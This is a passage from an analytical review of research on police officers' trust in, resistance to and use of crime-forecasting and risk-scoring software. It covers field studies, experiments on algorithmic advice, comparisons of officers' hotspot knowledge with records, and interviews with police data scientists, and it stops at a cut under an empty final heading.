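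The advice was most useful when it surprised someone. In one case, a neighbor phoned about a threat in a house, and the responding officers treated it as a quarrel between two brothers. The incident later received a very high score. A member of staff read the history, which suggested that the boy who made the threat was capable of fetching a knife, and the police put stronger protection in place. In Los Angeles, a sergeant driving with Brayne made a detour to look at a forecast box because he thought its location was odd.

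Developers could therefore ask officers which places and people they already watch, and show only the rest. But the woman in the murder inquiry would also have been a surprise. A name no officer recognizes is either a risk everyone missed or a mistake in the records, so a list of surprises is useful only if officers have time to open the files.

### Methods that nobody explains

The British officers who had used crime forecasts told Sandhu and Fussey that they doubted them mainly because the advice was obvious and the data were biased. Critics often object that companies keep their forecasting methods secret, but there is little evidence that officers resent this, and it was not among the main reasons these officers gave.

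The English force had published its method internally. Officers could see the parts of each score and open a spreadsheet that explained the calculation, but even the power users knew only in general terms how it worked. They trusted a score because they could check the case files to see what had probably caused it. Marciniak also describes a study by Waardenburg and colleagues in which intelligence analysts largely abandoned automated predictions, because police managers expected to be told why an area needed attention and the software gave no reasons.

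In both cases, the people using the output wanted a reason they could check against what they knew of a person or place. An explanation such as "two burglaries on this street since Friday, both through back windows" would give them one, and officers would also learn what to look for. Being told that the model has three inputs would not give them such a reason. A developer who has spent time on patrol is more likely to think of the first kind of explanation.

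### Systems that watch officers

On her first ride-along, Brayne saw an officer type his location into the car's computer when he arrived at a scene. She asked why this wasn't automatic. He explained that every car had a device that could report its position every five seconds, but the department had left the devices off because police union representatives objected.

Officers in Los Angeles had reasons to connect data with discipline. From 2001 to 2009 the department was under a consent decree, an agreement with the US Justice Department that followed a series of scandals. The decree required a data system to manage risks posed by the department's own employees, and data sharing spread from there. Brayne told Probable Causation that patrol officers resisted the newer tools more than managers did and saw them as an extension of managerial control.

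A British chief inspector developing forecasting software had plans that would justify such worries. He imagined a phone app that would alert an officer near a hotspot, let her accept the task with a tap, and tell her, for example, to patrol on foot for 20 minutes. He compared it to the way Uber sends work to its drivers. Because he expected officers to resist, he wanted to award points for reaching a hotspot and for finishing the task, publish the scores, and praise the leaders. He complained that officers liked driving on fast main roads and so missed the hotspots on side streets. He was probably right about that, but officers could still reasonably dislike being publicly ranked on how well they followed an app's instructions.

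The English force automatically recorded how much each officer used its platform, though Marciniak did not find managers using the scores to supervise officers directly. One interviewee there feared "faceless policing", in which people at headquarters set priorities for places they do not know. Researchers have noticed a similar shift in other countries, including Scotland, and call it "abstract police". *Algorithmic crime prevention* (2024), a study of a crime-mapping unit in a German state police office, describes abstract police as becoming more rigid and formal, and more distant from citizens.

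Better knowledge of patrol would not remove this kind of distrust. An analyst who learned exactly how officers spend a quiet hour might make it worse, unless the department had already decided who could see the results.

### Blame that stays with the officer

The chief inspector in the English force feared that someone with a high score would commit a serious crime, and that somebody at the inquiry would say, "It was there. Why didn't you do it?" His fear had nothing to do with the scores' accuracy.

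The same fear also made officers want the scores. Offender managers could not keep track of everyone arrested for burglary or robbery, and the software might show them someone they would otherwise have missed. In meetings where officers shared out staff and money, they could ignore a high score if they explained why, and the explanation then protected them.

The chief inspector was anxious because his list produced more names than he could handle. Every week or two, a couple of new names reached the top, and working with one person took three to six months. If two names arrived every two weeks, he would have 13 to 26 people to deal with at any time. He thought he could manage one or two. He had no policy for choosing among them, so he went by gut instinct. On paper, he had received a warning about everyone else on the list and done nothing.

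If the people who build these lists knew how much work an officer can take on, they could cut the lists to a length that officers can act on. Managers would still have to decide in advance what they will count as a reasonable response to a score.

### Foot-dragging and spoiled data

Brayne and Christin found that police and court staff resisted in similar ways. Both groups complied as little and as slowly as they could, and they obscured the data the systems depended on. They resented the systems because they feared deskilling and surveillance by managers. Court staff could ignore the scores without consequences, but police were under more direct pressure to use the tools. Brayne and Christin attribute this difference to the police department's stricter hierarchy and closer oversight.

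British officers had found a way around the chief inspector's points before he awarded any. Some told Sandhu and Fussey that they would switch the software on but rarely follow it, and others said they would turn it off. A minority, the most skeptical officers, considered this a sensible response to a biased tool.

Such resistance can mislead anyone who evaluates a forecast. A manager who counted how many officers had the app running would think nearly all of them used it. In Los Angeles, officers reported their own minutes in the forecast boxes. If they typed 20 minutes after staying for 10, patrol would appear to prevent half as much crime per minute as it really did. Brayne doesn't report that officers did this, but with the locators switched off, nobody could have checked.

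### Where the discretion goes

Brayne and Christin argue that crime forecasts and risk scores don't replace discretion but move it to parts of the organization where fewer people can see it and hold anyone to account.

The "chronic offenders" list in Los Angeles's Operation LASER gave a person five points each for a violent criminal history, a known gang affiliation, a past arrest with a handgun, and being on parole or probation, plus one point for each contact with police. Five stops counted as much as an arrest with a handgun. An officer explained to Brayne that a listed man might collect points by being stopped for jaywalking one day and for not using his turn signal the next. A person's rank therefore depended partly on how often officers chose to stop him.

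The stop records would not show this either. Galoob explains in *Nightmarish Implements*, a review of Brayne's later book, that the bulletins on these people stated that being on the list could not be the "sole basis" for detaining anyone. The officer needed another reason, so the record lists "jaywalking". An analyst would see a minor violation and not the bulletin that drew the officer's attention to the man.

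Some of the discretion moves to people who never meet the public. *Towards a Sedimentology of Information Infrastructures* describes a police data operator who typed officers' paper reports into a mapping system in 2010. Some reports gave only "susp." instead of details. The system required a type of offense, so the operator chose "Theft" from the list. The database then connected the person in the report with theft, though the officer had not written that down.

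In the English force, a person wanted for shoplifting could become a priority for arrest because of a high score. The officers handling a case once largely decided how hard to pursue a shoplifter, but that now depends partly on whoever scored murder at 100 and burglary at 40. Officers still choose whether to filter the list by neighborhood or by date of release from custody, and each filter puts different names at the top.

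Egbert and Leese found that German and Swiss analysts also used discretion by adjusting the software's settings, correcting its inputs and overruling its results, and that they were more willing to do so when they decided as a team. Marciniak cites probation studies by Robinson and by Hannah-Moffat and colleagues in which staff who disagreed with a risk score changed what they entered until the score matched their own judgment, sometimes because they thought the score was racially biased. The staff may have been right, but anyone who later checked those scores against outcomes would have been testing the staff's judgment and attributing the results to the software.

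The evidence that discretion moves is strong, because researchers in several countries saw it happen with different tools. The claim that it becomes less visible needs qualifying, because an officer's decision to let someone go was hardly visible to begin with, as Joseph Goldstein pointed out in 1960. Changes in a database can leave a log, unlike a quiet word at a front door. In Washington, though, the records software logged every change of category, but no unit routinely read the logs. Discretion is easier to inspect in its new location in principle, but someone has to be assigned to do it.

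### Whether distrust is a way to avoid scrutiny

A skeptic could say that all these complaints are excuses. Patrol officers have long worked with little supervision, and they will find fault with any system that reduces their freedom by directing or recording them, however good it is. The union's objection to the locators fits this reading. So does the fact that many British officers wanted to remedy biased forecasts by leaving the final decision to officers, whose stops had helped to create the bias. Christin's *Algorithms in practice* (2017) found legal professionals and web journalists using much the same tactics to limit the effect of algorithms on their work. Since journalists don't work with crime data, this suggests that people resent being measured in any occupation.

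This objection does not refute the complaint about data, because the complaint does not depend on officers' word. Inspectors in England and Wales and researchers in San Diego measured the errors independently. People with no patrol work to protect make the same complaint. A developer of forecasting software told Sandhu and Fussey that old police intelligence, from 1995 for example, was probably racially biased. Brayne told Probable Causation that civilian employees in Los Angeles were sometimes more critical of the technology than sworn officers.

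The claim that forecasts are obvious should be tested, and an easy way is to compare officers' own picks with the software's, as Philadelphia could have done. The Los Angeles captain whose officers dismissed outside data asked them why there was still crime in places they knew so well. That was a good question but not quite a fair one, since an officer may know where burglaries happen and have no means of stopping them.

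The skeptic's case is strongest on surveillance, but even here officers have a legitimate worry. Brayne describes the same problem with the public's data as "function creep", the use of information for a purpose other than the one it was collected for. A department that installs trackers to evaluate a forecast could use the data as evidence in a disciplinary case a year later. The department could find out how much of the resistance comes from this worry by promising, in an agreement with the union, that only outside researchers would see the data. If officers still refused, the skeptical explanation would be much more plausible.

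### Recorded and observed knowledge in Norway

The most recent of these studies, by Gundhus and colleagues, concerns Norway's national system for using police data. The police adopted an "Intelligence Doctrine" in 2014 that requires managers to say what they need to know. Staff then collect, process and analyze information and report back to the managers, who decide what to do. The doctrine treats data as raw material. It warns that an analyst's background and experience influence the result, and tells analysts to use social science methods to overcome this.

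Police in one of the two districts used these reports to decide where to send staff, and police in the other used them to prevent youth crime. Officers' responses ranged from adopting the recorded data to rejecting it. They relied on intuition to choose what to enter in Indicia, the national crime intelligence register, so the personal judgment that the doctrine was meant to keep out of the analysis had already shaped the data.

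Intelligence staff also kept returning to the same people and problems because they started with what was already in the registers. This resembles the feedback loop in crime forecasts, but it can happen without forecasting software. Suppose a youth officer has seen a group of teenagers settle down over the spring. A report drawn from the register will include their old offenses but not her observation, unless she writes an entry saying that nothing has happened. Officers who doubted the recorded data still had to deal with it, because it shaped what the organization treated as known.

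The Norwegian study supports the older findings on one important point, that officers keep using their own judgment around and inside a system designed to limit it. It found varied attitudes more than outright distrust, and some officers welcomed the data. The tools it examined were searchable registers and charts of criminal networks. Gundhus and colleagues expect that AI may change how officers use recorded data, but don't predict how.

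None of these studies covers software that drafts reports or analyzes camera footage, but the five complaints suggest how officers might respond. An officer who was present can spot many of the errors in a drafted report, so bad data is easier to correct there than in a risk score. The complaint about obvious advice doesn't apply, because a draft doesn't give advice. But the officer signs the report, so she will probably be blamed for any error she misses. Software that analyzes footage is likely to meet stronger opposition. The Los Angeles project on traffic stops examines how officers speak to drivers, and a department that adopted such a tool could supervise every filmed conversation, in far more detail than was possible with the car locators that the union had kept switched off.

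## Experiments on how officers weigh a system's advice against their own judgment

Interviews show that many officers think they already know the information the software gives them. But interviews cannot show whether those officers are right, or what officers do when they disagree with the advice. To find out, some researchers have given officers a map or a recommendation and recorded what they did with it. Others have compared the places officers name with the places in the records.

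### A crime map with adjustable settings

*Are We Asking the Right Questions?* (Haque and colleagues, 2024) reports a study in which 60 people in Milwaukee used a crime map built to resemble the ones in police departments. The study ran from May to August 2019. The participants were 39 residents with no relevant background, 14 people with a background in software or data science, and seven officers of various ranks who had used crime maps at work.

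In a session of 60 to 90 minutes, each participant worked with three maps, each showing one kind of crime (robbery, larceny or vehicle theft) in one month. The clusters were distinct on the first map but ran into one another on the third. Participants estimated the lowest and highest number of hotspots on each map. They then placed five circles, each the size of the area one patrol unit could cover, where they thought police would do the most good. They could also change the map's settings and redraw it. Afterwards they filled in a questionnaire on mental effort and gave an interview.

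The map used kernel density estimation, one of the most common methods for drawing hotspots. The software puts a small hill over the location of each crime, adds the hills together and colors the map by the total height. The height at any point is

height = 1 / (n × h²) × the sum, over all crimes, of K(d / h)

Here n is the number of crimes, d is the distance from the point to a crime, h is the bandwidth, which sets the width of each hill, and K is the kernel, which sets its shape. The Milwaukee map used a bell curve, K(u) = e^(−u²/2) / 2π, unless the participant picked another shape. Dividing by n × h² keeps the total volume under the surface at 1, so wider hills are lower. If next month's crimes follow the same pattern, the surface estimates how likely a crime is to fall in each place.

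The bandwidth can change the picture completely. Suppose two burglaries happen 400 meters apart, and the scale is set so that each adds a height of 1 at its own address.

| Bandwidth | Height at each burglary | Height halfway between them |
|---|---|---|
| 100 meters | 1.00 | 0.27 |
| 300 meters | 1.41 | 1.60 |

The map shows two hotspots with the narrow bandwidth, but with the wide one it shows a single hotspot halfway between the burglaries, where no burglary happened. Macbeth and Ariel, who studied hotspots in Northern Ireland, report that some researchers object to this smoothing because it can also mark places where no crime could happen. Others reply that a smaller bandwidth reduces the problem. But with a very small bandwidth, the map shows little more than a dot for each past crime.

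The Milwaukee participants could choose among four bandwidths, from 0.0025 to 0.01, with 0.005 as the default. If these are degrees of latitude, the range is about 280 to 1,100 meters.

### What the officers did with the map

All three groups counted more hotspots than the researchers had agreed were there.

| Group | Participants | Lowest estimate too high by | Highest estimate too high by |
|---|---|---|---|
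| Residents | 39 | 8.8 | 13.6 |
| Technical participants | 14 | 15.6 | 21.2 |
| Officers | 7 | 13.4 | 18.3 |

In the body of the paper, the researchers say the officers were the group that overestimated and the technical participants were close to the right number. But in the averages above, which come from the appendix, the technical participants were furthest off. The safer conclusion is only that the officers counted more hotspots than the residents did.

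The standard is also questionable, because the number of hotspots on such a map changes with the bandwidth. The officers matched the colored patches to particular intersections, whereas the residents thought in terms of neighborhoods. An officer who sees four trouble spots inside one patch may be counting at a finer scale. The researchers also suggest that officers may overestimate crime in some communities, but the exercise could not distinguish between these two explanations.

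The groups also placed their patrols differently. Residents and technical participants spread the circles out so that most neighborhoods would see some police. The officers put them close together so that a unit in trouble could get help quickly, and they asked for more than five. The Philadelphia officers who were angry at having to ignore colleagues would probably have understood why. Software that places patrols only to maximize the predicted crime they cover would rate the officers' arrangement as inefficient.

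None of the officers changed a setting, even when the researchers urged them to. Many of the other participants did, and some made a game of guessing what would happen. One officer said that such algorithms usually give "some satisfactory outcomes" and that the input data was what mattered. Another said that the department's real-time map ran on calls for service. The officer added that when a caller cannot say why someone looks suspicious, it usually means the person is Black, but police have to respond anyway. Changing the bandwidth setting would not remove those calls from the map.

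The officers seem to have put effort into the task. On average they reported more mental effort than the other groups, and they were confident in their results.

### Two explanations for keeping the first map

Haque and colleagues offer two explanations. One is anchoring bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on the first information one receives. On this view, the officers accepted the default map because they saw it first and it seemed to confirm what they knew.

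The other explanation is that the tool didn't predict what the officers needed. It estimated where recorded crime was dense, but the officers were looking for particular intersections where they could concentrate patrols with backup nearby. They asked for district boundaries, links between different kinds of crime, and findings from investigations, which changing the shape of the hills would not have provided.

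The second explanation fits the results better. Officers who were anchored on the first map should have stayed close to its number of hotspots, but even their lowest estimates were about 13 too high. The study could not properly test anchoring, because everyone started from the same default settings. A test would give some officers a first map with a narrow bandwidth and others one with a wide bandwidth, then compare where they placed their patrols. If the placements did not differ, the officers were probably not using the map at all.

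The officers were wary of the people who make such maps. One said that analysts could learn a lot about crime on the job, but worried that someone with only a computing degree and no experience of dealing with people or police departments might arrive and announce, "Hey, we're going to do things by the numbers now." Another had received predictions that did not match what the team knew of its neighborhoods, and nobody had explained the algorithm that produced them.

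A technical participant was wary of analysts for a different reason, saying that even someone with a doctorate in crime algorithms might be narrow-minded if nobody ever challenged their work. Residents questioned the purpose of the map, and some suspected police would use it to find where they could write the most tickets.

Seven officers are too few to show how common any of this is. If 35 percent of officers would change the settings, a group of seven would include none who would about one time in 20 (0.65⁷ ≈ 0.05). The other groups may also have differed from the officers in more than occupation. Nearly half of the participants were 18 to 21, and students may enjoy playing with settings regardless of what they know about police work. The study is better evidence that certain reasons exist, since one officer with a good reason for keeping patrols close together is enough to show that a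 tool that ignores backup is missing something.

### Advice that agrees with the officer

Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen (2023), in *Just like I thought*, studied how 124 Dutch police officers respond to a computer's advice. Some researchers worry about automation bias, in which officers follow a computer even when other evidence shows it is wrong. Others expect confirmation bias, in which officers accept advice mainly when it supports what they already think.

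In a 2021 online survey, officers read up to three scenarios: a burglary, a cash machine robbery and a stabbing. In each one, the officer had to help close off the area by going to one of two locations. A mock system, modeled on one the Dutch police were developing, predicted the offenders' escape routes and recommended a location.

The researchers had already interviewed officers to learn which location they would favor. After the cash machine robbery, officers favored the location near the highway, because such robbers nearly always escape in fast cars. The researchers randomly varied whether the system recommended the favored location or the other one, and whether it gave a reason, such as that robbery suspects often flee by the highway. Officers rated their trust in the advice from 1 to 7 and chose a location. They completed 294 scenarios.

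| Advice | Average trust without a reason | Average trust with a reason |
|---|---|---|
| Against officers' usual judgment | 4.73 | 4.98 |
| In line with it | 5.26 | 5.25 |

Officers trusted the advice about 0.38 points more when it fitted their usual judgment, a modest difference but one that is unlikely to be due to chance. Selten and colleagues conclude that officers lean toward confirmation bias and "do not blindly trust" the technology. Even the contrary advice scored above 4, the middle of the scale, though, so the officers did not simply reject it.

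The effect on what officers did was probably smaller still. Each extra point of trust was associated with about 27 percent higher odds of following the advice. An increase of 0.38 points would raise the odds by about 10 percent, which would move an officer's chance of following the advice from 50 percent to about 52 percent. This estimate includes only the effect through trust, and the advice may have influenced choices in other ways. The researchers also had a group that got no advice, which could have shown what officers would do unaided, but they left it out of the analysis because it was not relevant to their hypotheses.

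### When it is reasonable to prefer agreeable advice

It can be rational to trust advice more when it agrees with you. Suppose that an officer is 80 percent sure that a robber will take the highway, and that the system picks the right one of two locations 70 percent of the time. If it recommends the highway, the chance that it is right is (0.8 × 0.7) / (0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3), or about 90 percent. If it recommends the other location, the chance is (0.2 × 0.7) / (0.2 × 0.7 + 0.8 × 0.3), or about 37 percent. A rational officer would trust the first recommendation far more than the second, and would go to the highway in both cases.

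| System's accuracy | Chance it is right when it agrees with the officer | Chance it is right when it disagrees |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 90% | 37% |
| 90% | 97% | 69% |

An officer choosing between two locations should follow a system's advice over their own judgment only if the system's accuracy is higher than their confidence in that judgment. This rule assumes that the officer and the system make independent mistakes, which is doubtful if both learned from the same patrols.

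The Dutch officers had no record of the system's past accuracy, and the crimes were invented, so neither location was right or wrong. The experiment therefore shows that officers give weight to their prior judgment, but not that they give it too much. To test that, a researcher would have to tell officers how often the system had been right and see whether those with a very accurate system still overruled it. Either way, Selten and colleagues are right that an officer who overrules bad advice may also overrule advice that would have corrected a prejudice.

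### Whether explanations help

Developers often hope that giving reasons for a system's advice will help officers decide when to rely on it. In the Dutch experiment, a reason raised trust by only about 0.13 points, which could easily be chance. The sample was too small to rule out a useful effect, and the true increase could plausibly be as high as 0.40. Trust rose only when the advice contradicted the officer's own judgment, which is where one would expect a reason to matter most, but this pattern could also be chance.

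In *Even explanations will not help in trusting [this] fundamentally biased system* (2025), Mehrotra, van Delden and colleagues tested explanations more thoroughly. They recruited 180 lay people online and 12 retired Dutch officers. They used retired officers because serving ones were hesitant to take part while the European Union's AI Act was under discussion. In each of eight rounds, participants read short investigation notes and picked a hotspot to patrol. An AI assistant then named its choice, and participants made a final decision. Depending on the group, the assistant gave no explanation, a written one, a visual one or both. Participants gained 10 points for each correct choice and lost 10 for each wrong one.

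The type of explanation did not affect whether people followed good advice and rejected bad advice. Lay people found the visual and combined explanations more useful than no explanation, but they did not trust the assistant more or make better choices. Among the retired officers, those who saw the combined explanations reported more trust, 61 compared with 41 on a scale from −100 to 100, but this is very weak evidence because only 12 officers were divided among four groups.

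The officers averaged about four correct choices out of eight and the lay people about three. But the correct answers were artificial, because the researchers decided in advance, for each round, whether the assistant and the notes would be right. The assistant had good data in four rounds and poor data in the other four, and it was right in two rounds of each kind. Learning that the assistant had good data therefore did not help participants decide whether to follow it.

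The notes described the participant as either new to the area or experienced there, and they were right in all four of the experienced rounds but only one of the others. Someone who followed the notes in the experienced rounds and the assistant in the rest would have scored six. The study suggests that participants did not find this strategy on their own. It does not show that an explanation would fail if it gave some indication of whether the advice was right.

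In their comments, participants responded differently to the same advice. One retired officer wrote that using AI in predictive policing is "fundamentally wrong" because nobody can train a system to do policing. Another appreciated learning of a military unit in one area, since police would have to work with it. Half of the officers said they reasoned first and then looked at the assistant's choice. Among the lay people, 12 said they went along with the assistant when an explanation was hard to follow.

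Explanations seem to influence the public more than officers. Nieuwenhuizen, Meijer and colleagues (2025), in *Explanations Increase Citizen Trust in Police Algorithmic Recommender Systems*, found in two experiments that explanations of any kind raised citizens' trust in recommendations from the police. They suggest that citizens may be responding to the government's effort to explain. Citizens who ask the police for advice are less likely than officers to have a view of their own to compare it with.

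More trust is not necessarily an improvement, though. *Explainable AI Is No Silver Bullet* (Bruijnes, Grimmelikhuijsen and Robeer, 2025) defines the goal as reliance that avoids both stubborn rejection and complacent acceptance. To reach it, an officer needs to know how good both the system and her own judgment are.

### How accurate officers are about hotspots

Ratcliffe and McCullagh (2001), in *Chasing Ghosts?*, tested a saying among British police that a good officer knows where the crime is happening. They asked 65 patrol officers in Nottinghamshire to mark the hotspots for three kinds of crime on street maps of their own areas, then compared the marks with hotspots calculated from police records. The table adds up their results for three areas. The last column shows the share of marks that would have landed in a hotspot if officers had placed them at random.

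| Crime | Marks inside a recorded hotspot | Expected at random |
|---|---|---|
| Burglary of homes | 109 of 147 (74%) | 15% |
| Burglary of other buildings | 40 of 97 (41%) | 13% |
| Vehicle crime | 67 of 129 (52%) | 18% |

The officers beat chance for every kind of crime, but they were much better at home burglary than at the others. Random marks are easy to beat, since some would fall on parks and other places where nobody would expect a burglary. The records also covered the year to April 1997, while the officers were thinking of the following autumn and winter, so some misses may be hotspots that had moved.

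Group discussions with the officers suggest why their knowledge was uneven. They took home burglary seriously and remembered distressed victims. They rarely attended vehicle crimes, which staff usually recorded over the phone. One sergeant said that an officer might start a shift with 20 vehicle crimes and two burglaries on the board, and that the burglaries were much easier to remember. The records showed that vehicle crime was concentrated, but officers thought it was spread all over their areas.

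The police had also begun to send specialists to burglaries, and an inspector worried that patrol officers were losing knowledge as a result. If that is right, officers' craft is most reliable for the kinds of incident they attend, and it can weaken within a few years if others start attending instead. An officer in Nottinghamshire would then have had good grounds to overrule a forecast of home burglaries but poor grounds to overrule one of car thefts.

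Officers' knowledge of their area may also be slow to reflect change. McLaughlin, Johnson and colleagues (2007) later surveyed officers in three British police areas and found that the officers had a fairly accurate idea of where home burglaries had happened over the past year, but a less accurate one for the past two weeks. Short-term hotspots may be harder to know because they move, so a forecast that updates daily could be most useful for finding them.

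### Officers' patrol areas in Northern Ireland

Macbeth (2015), in *Evidence-Based vs. Experience-Based Targeting of Crime and Harm Hotspots in Northern Ireland*, compared 79 areas that officers in the northwest had marked for extra patrol in 2014 with hotspots in that year's records. The officers had drawn these areas in the department's location-tracking software as part of their ordinary work. Macbeth defined a hotspot as a street segment, usually the stretch of road between two junctions, with an unusually high number of crimes and reports of antisocial behavior.

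| Street segments | Hotspots | Not hotspots | Share that were hotspots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inside officers' areas | 99 | 3,971 | 2.4% |
| Outside them | 164 | 14,983 | 1.1% |

Macbeth concludes that more than 97 percent of the marked streets were wrong and that patrols there wasted police resources. Her odds ratio of about 2.3 means that streets inside the officers' areas were more than twice as likely to be hotspots as streets outside, but she takes it to mean that officers picked wrong streets more than twice as often as right ones. The 97 percent is also largely a result of how much the officers marked. They marked 4,070 street segments, and the whole region had only 263 hotspots. Even if they had marked every hotspot, about 94 percent of the marked streets would still have counted as errors.

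It is fairer to criticize the officers for missing 62 percent of the hotspots even though they marked about a fifth of all street segments. In Londonderry, the largest city, streets inside their areas were no more likely to be hotspots than streets outside. Macbeth used the records to identify 1.4 percent of segments that held 39 percent of crime, while all the officers' areas together held 31 percent.

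That comparison favors the records, because Macbeth found her hotspots in the same data that she used to judge them. She notes that she did not test which method better predicted future crime. But the number of incidents on each street was very similar from one year to the next (a correlation of 0.84 between 2013 and 2014), so an analyst could probably have found most of the hotspots in advance.

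The correlation between a street's home burglaries in 2013 and in 2014 was about zero, so the first year was almost no help in predicting the second. The officers did no better, since their burglary areas were no more likely than other places to contain burglary hotspots.

The officers may not have been trying to mark the same thing. They usually drew an area for about four weeks, often in response to a recent problem, but Macbeth judged it against a whole year. They drew 35 of the 79 areas for purposes such as road accidents, drugs or the security situation, or without a clear purpose. These 35 areas covered more streets than the other 44 combined. A patrol sent to prevent road accidents can be in the right place even if few crimes happen there.

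In a later article on the same areas, Macbeth and Ariel conclude that police should use statistics to decide where to go and officers' judgment to decide what to do there. The evidence supports the first part for crime as a whole but is much weaker for burglary. Neither study tested the second part, since neither measured how well officers chose their response.

### Why records are an imperfect judge

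Both studies treat recorded crime as the right answer, although records leave out much of what happens. When an officer's judgment about a street differs from the records, either could be wrong, and even when they match, both may contain the same mistake because officers produce many of the records.

In Northern Ireland, the gaps in the crime data are probably uneven. Macbeth notes that people who reject the legitimacy of the British government may not report crimes to the police, and that some areas are unsafe for officers to patrol. A street in such an area could have a lot of crime but few records. An officer might know this and still have good reason not to mark the street for extra patrol.

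Crime records are a better check on officers' judgment for some crimes than for others. In Nottinghamshire, officers said that victims of vehicle crime mostly wanted a report number for their insurance claim. That gives victims a reason to report wherever they live, so the records of vehicle crime were probably fairly complete. Gaps in the data are therefore less likely to explain the officers' weaker results on vehicle crime.

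People in a neighborhood may know about crime that analysts don't see in their data. *Where's The Crime?* compares calls to the police with the places that 35 police officers, former offenders and residents considered hotspots. All three groups named the same corner store, but it was not a hotspot in the call data, so their answer would be counted as wrong if calls were the standard.

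## Interviews with the people who build and run the systems

None of the seven officers who used the Milwaukee crime map changed the default bandwidth that someone had chosen for it. Data professionals, who prepare, analyze or model police data, constantly make choices like this. Laws and managers seldom specify which option to pick, so these professionals hold part of the discretion that, according to Brayne and Christin, moves to less visible parts of the organization.

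### Four choices in one Dutch forecast

*Behind the scenes of artificial intelligence* (Waardenburg, 2021) describes such choices in unusual detail. The Dutch police hired three data scientists in 2012 to build a crime forecast, the Crime Anticipation System, and tested it in five large cities in 2015. The system divides the country into small squares and estimates the chance of burglary, car theft and a few other crimes in each.

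The data scientists first had to choose a label, which is the outcome recorded for each past example the model learns from. Each example covered one square for two weeks, and the label recorded whether the crime happened in that time, not how often. Suppose that, over 20 such periods, one square had one burglary in each of ten periods and another had five burglaries in each of eight. The second square had four times as many burglaries, but a model that learned only from these labels would rate the first as riskier, and an officer who used it to choose one square to visit would go to the one with fewer burglaries.

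They also set thresholds, which determined whether a square appeared on the map and in what color. If the threshold is 2 percent, a square with a 2.1 percent chance of burglary appears and one with 1.9 percent does not. The officer sees a colored square next to a blank one and cannot tell that the risks are almost equal. A lower threshold would show her more squares than she could visit. At the station Waardenburg studied, the forecasts already covered about 28 time slots and 56 places a week.

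The time window caused an argument. People who come home to a burglary usually know only that it happened while they were out, so the report gives a range, such as 8 a.m. to 6 p.m. Staff at the station noticed that the system often predicted burglaries in the morning. After looking through the police files, they concluded that the data scientists had used the start of each range. If 100 homes were burgled at times spread evenly between 8 a.m. and 6 p.m., and every report gave that range, this method would record all 100 burglaries at 8 a.m.

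| Time slot | Burglaries counted by start time | Burglaries spread over the whole range |
|---|---|---|
| 8 a.m. to noon | 100 | 40 |
| Noon to 4 p.m. | 0 | 40 |
| 4 p.m. to 8 p.m. | 0 | 20 |

Morning patrols would get all the warnings and afternoon patrols none, though 60 of the 100 burglaries happened after noon. When the staff suggested another method, the data scientists replied that theirs was the "only scientifically proven method."

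The data scientists left out all data on individuals to prevent profiling. An officer therefore arrives in a grid square knowing that a burglary is likely but not whom to look for. She might talk to residents about their locks, or she might profile people herself by stopping anyone she thinks doesn't belong there.

### How Dutch data professionals see their responsibility

For *Understanding Data Professionals in the Police* (2023), Fest, Schäfer and colleagues interviewed 21 data professionals in the Dutch police for about an hour each about how they use their discretion. They also observed four online meetings of the force's data science community. Most interviewees had degrees in subjects such as artificial intelligence or mathematics. On average they had been in their jobs for less than two years, and they generally had no experience of street policing.

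The researchers focused on a decision all the interviewees would face: when a system is good enough to try out or put into use. Twelve interviewees admitted they usually had no benchmark for this. One had built a dashboard that turned green when a system was accurate enough. Asked how accurate that was, he said such standards are things "data scientists just kinda make up." If a program sorts 1,000 reports a week and the dashboard turns green at 80 percent accuracy instead of 95, users receive 200 wrongly sorted reports a week instead of 50.

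In at least nine interviews, data professionals said that their projects lacked clear goals, descriptions or deadlines. One described guessing what a manager wanted and proposing a few interpretations, which the manager usually accepted for lack of a better idea.

The interviewees cared about privacy and fairness, and many had joined the police to do some good. All but one knew of the official guidelines, but they did not use them regularly. None could recall checking their reading of the rules with a lawyer or privacy officer before building it into a system. They also sometimes made choices about values without recognizing them as such. One talked about having a model include signs that a person's behavior was improving and called this "just quality, not ethics," but agreed, when asked, that it could probably be both. Including those signs could determine whether police keep visiting someone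 with an old record who has since settled down.

Fest and colleagues identify four reasons that interviewees gave for feeling less responsible.

| Reason | Interviewees who gave it | What it overlooks |
|---|---|---|
| The work is far from citizens | 10 of 21 | A ranked list affects whom police look into |
| Other people share or check the decisions | About 85 percent | The others may be relying on the developer |
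| The system is still an experiment | 12 of 21 | Police may act on its results during the trial |
| It is too early to think about values | Not counted | Early choices are easily forgotten and left in place |

One interviewee said that "no one gets shot because I put something at the top of a list," then conceded that the software does influence whom police pursue. Relying on other people in the chain to catch mistakes is a weak safeguard. In an experiment, Dutch officers choosing between two locations trusted advice more when it matched their usual judgment, so they might be least likely to question a mistake that fit what they already believed.

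Some of the distance is real, because about three-quarters of the interviewees worked at least partly on tools meant mainly for other data professionals, such as software that turns speech into searchable text. Fest and colleagues attribute the distancing to the unclear responsibilities of a new profession rather than blaming individuals, and they suggest a code of conduct and better quality control. Their interviews are good evidence of how people justify their choices but weaker evidence of how they make them. The Dutch police also build many of their own systems and have publicly committed to ethical standards, so the patterns might differ at forces that have not done so, or at companies that sell software to the police.

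### The "back end" in Chicago

In *The Numbers Tell the Story*, Kim (2019) found similar attitudes in a very different setting. Kim, then an undergraduate at the University of Chicago, interviewed eight men who worked on police technology at two universities and a telecommunications company. Two had been police officers. Most described their work as the "back end," a technical job separate from what police did with the results.

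One engineer had written software to search hundreds of videos of a political demonstration for a particular sound. He did not know which police department had asked for it, and said that "to me, it just comes as a problem." A data scientist who produced crime forecasts did not know how the department used them. He relied for feedback on one police officer, who had told him early on that picking up a grandmother on the street would give better predictions. That officer may have been right, but one officer's feedback cannot represent every district and shift.

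When Kim asked about bias, the interviewees mostly placed it in the data or in officers' minds. One of the former officers expected police to misuse advanced tools because "they're just cops." Several thought it was enough to publish their code for anyone to check. People who read the code can find a threshold or a missing variable, but they can't learn from it what an officer does on the block the system selects, and few residents of that block have the time or training to read it.

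A data scientist who worked alongside police every day understood both sides better. He had found a pattern in vehicle thefts by looking at six months of data, when officers normally looked at a week or two. Vehicle crime was also one of the things officers in Nottinghamshire knew least about. But he had learned that his own data could mislead him. Some areas that a model rated as dangerous had no shootings, and it turned out that "the police were there the whole time."

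Kim argues that the separation lets data scientists lend their prestige to biased policing while leaving officers to take the blame. Her evidence shows that some data scientists think this way, but not how many. She had hoped for about 20 interviews, most of those who agreed were from her own university, and people more critical of the police were probably more willing to talk. The interviewees who knew least about patrol had jobs that gave them little reason to learn about it, so they were not necessarily indifferent.

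### What 40 people in Police Scotland said

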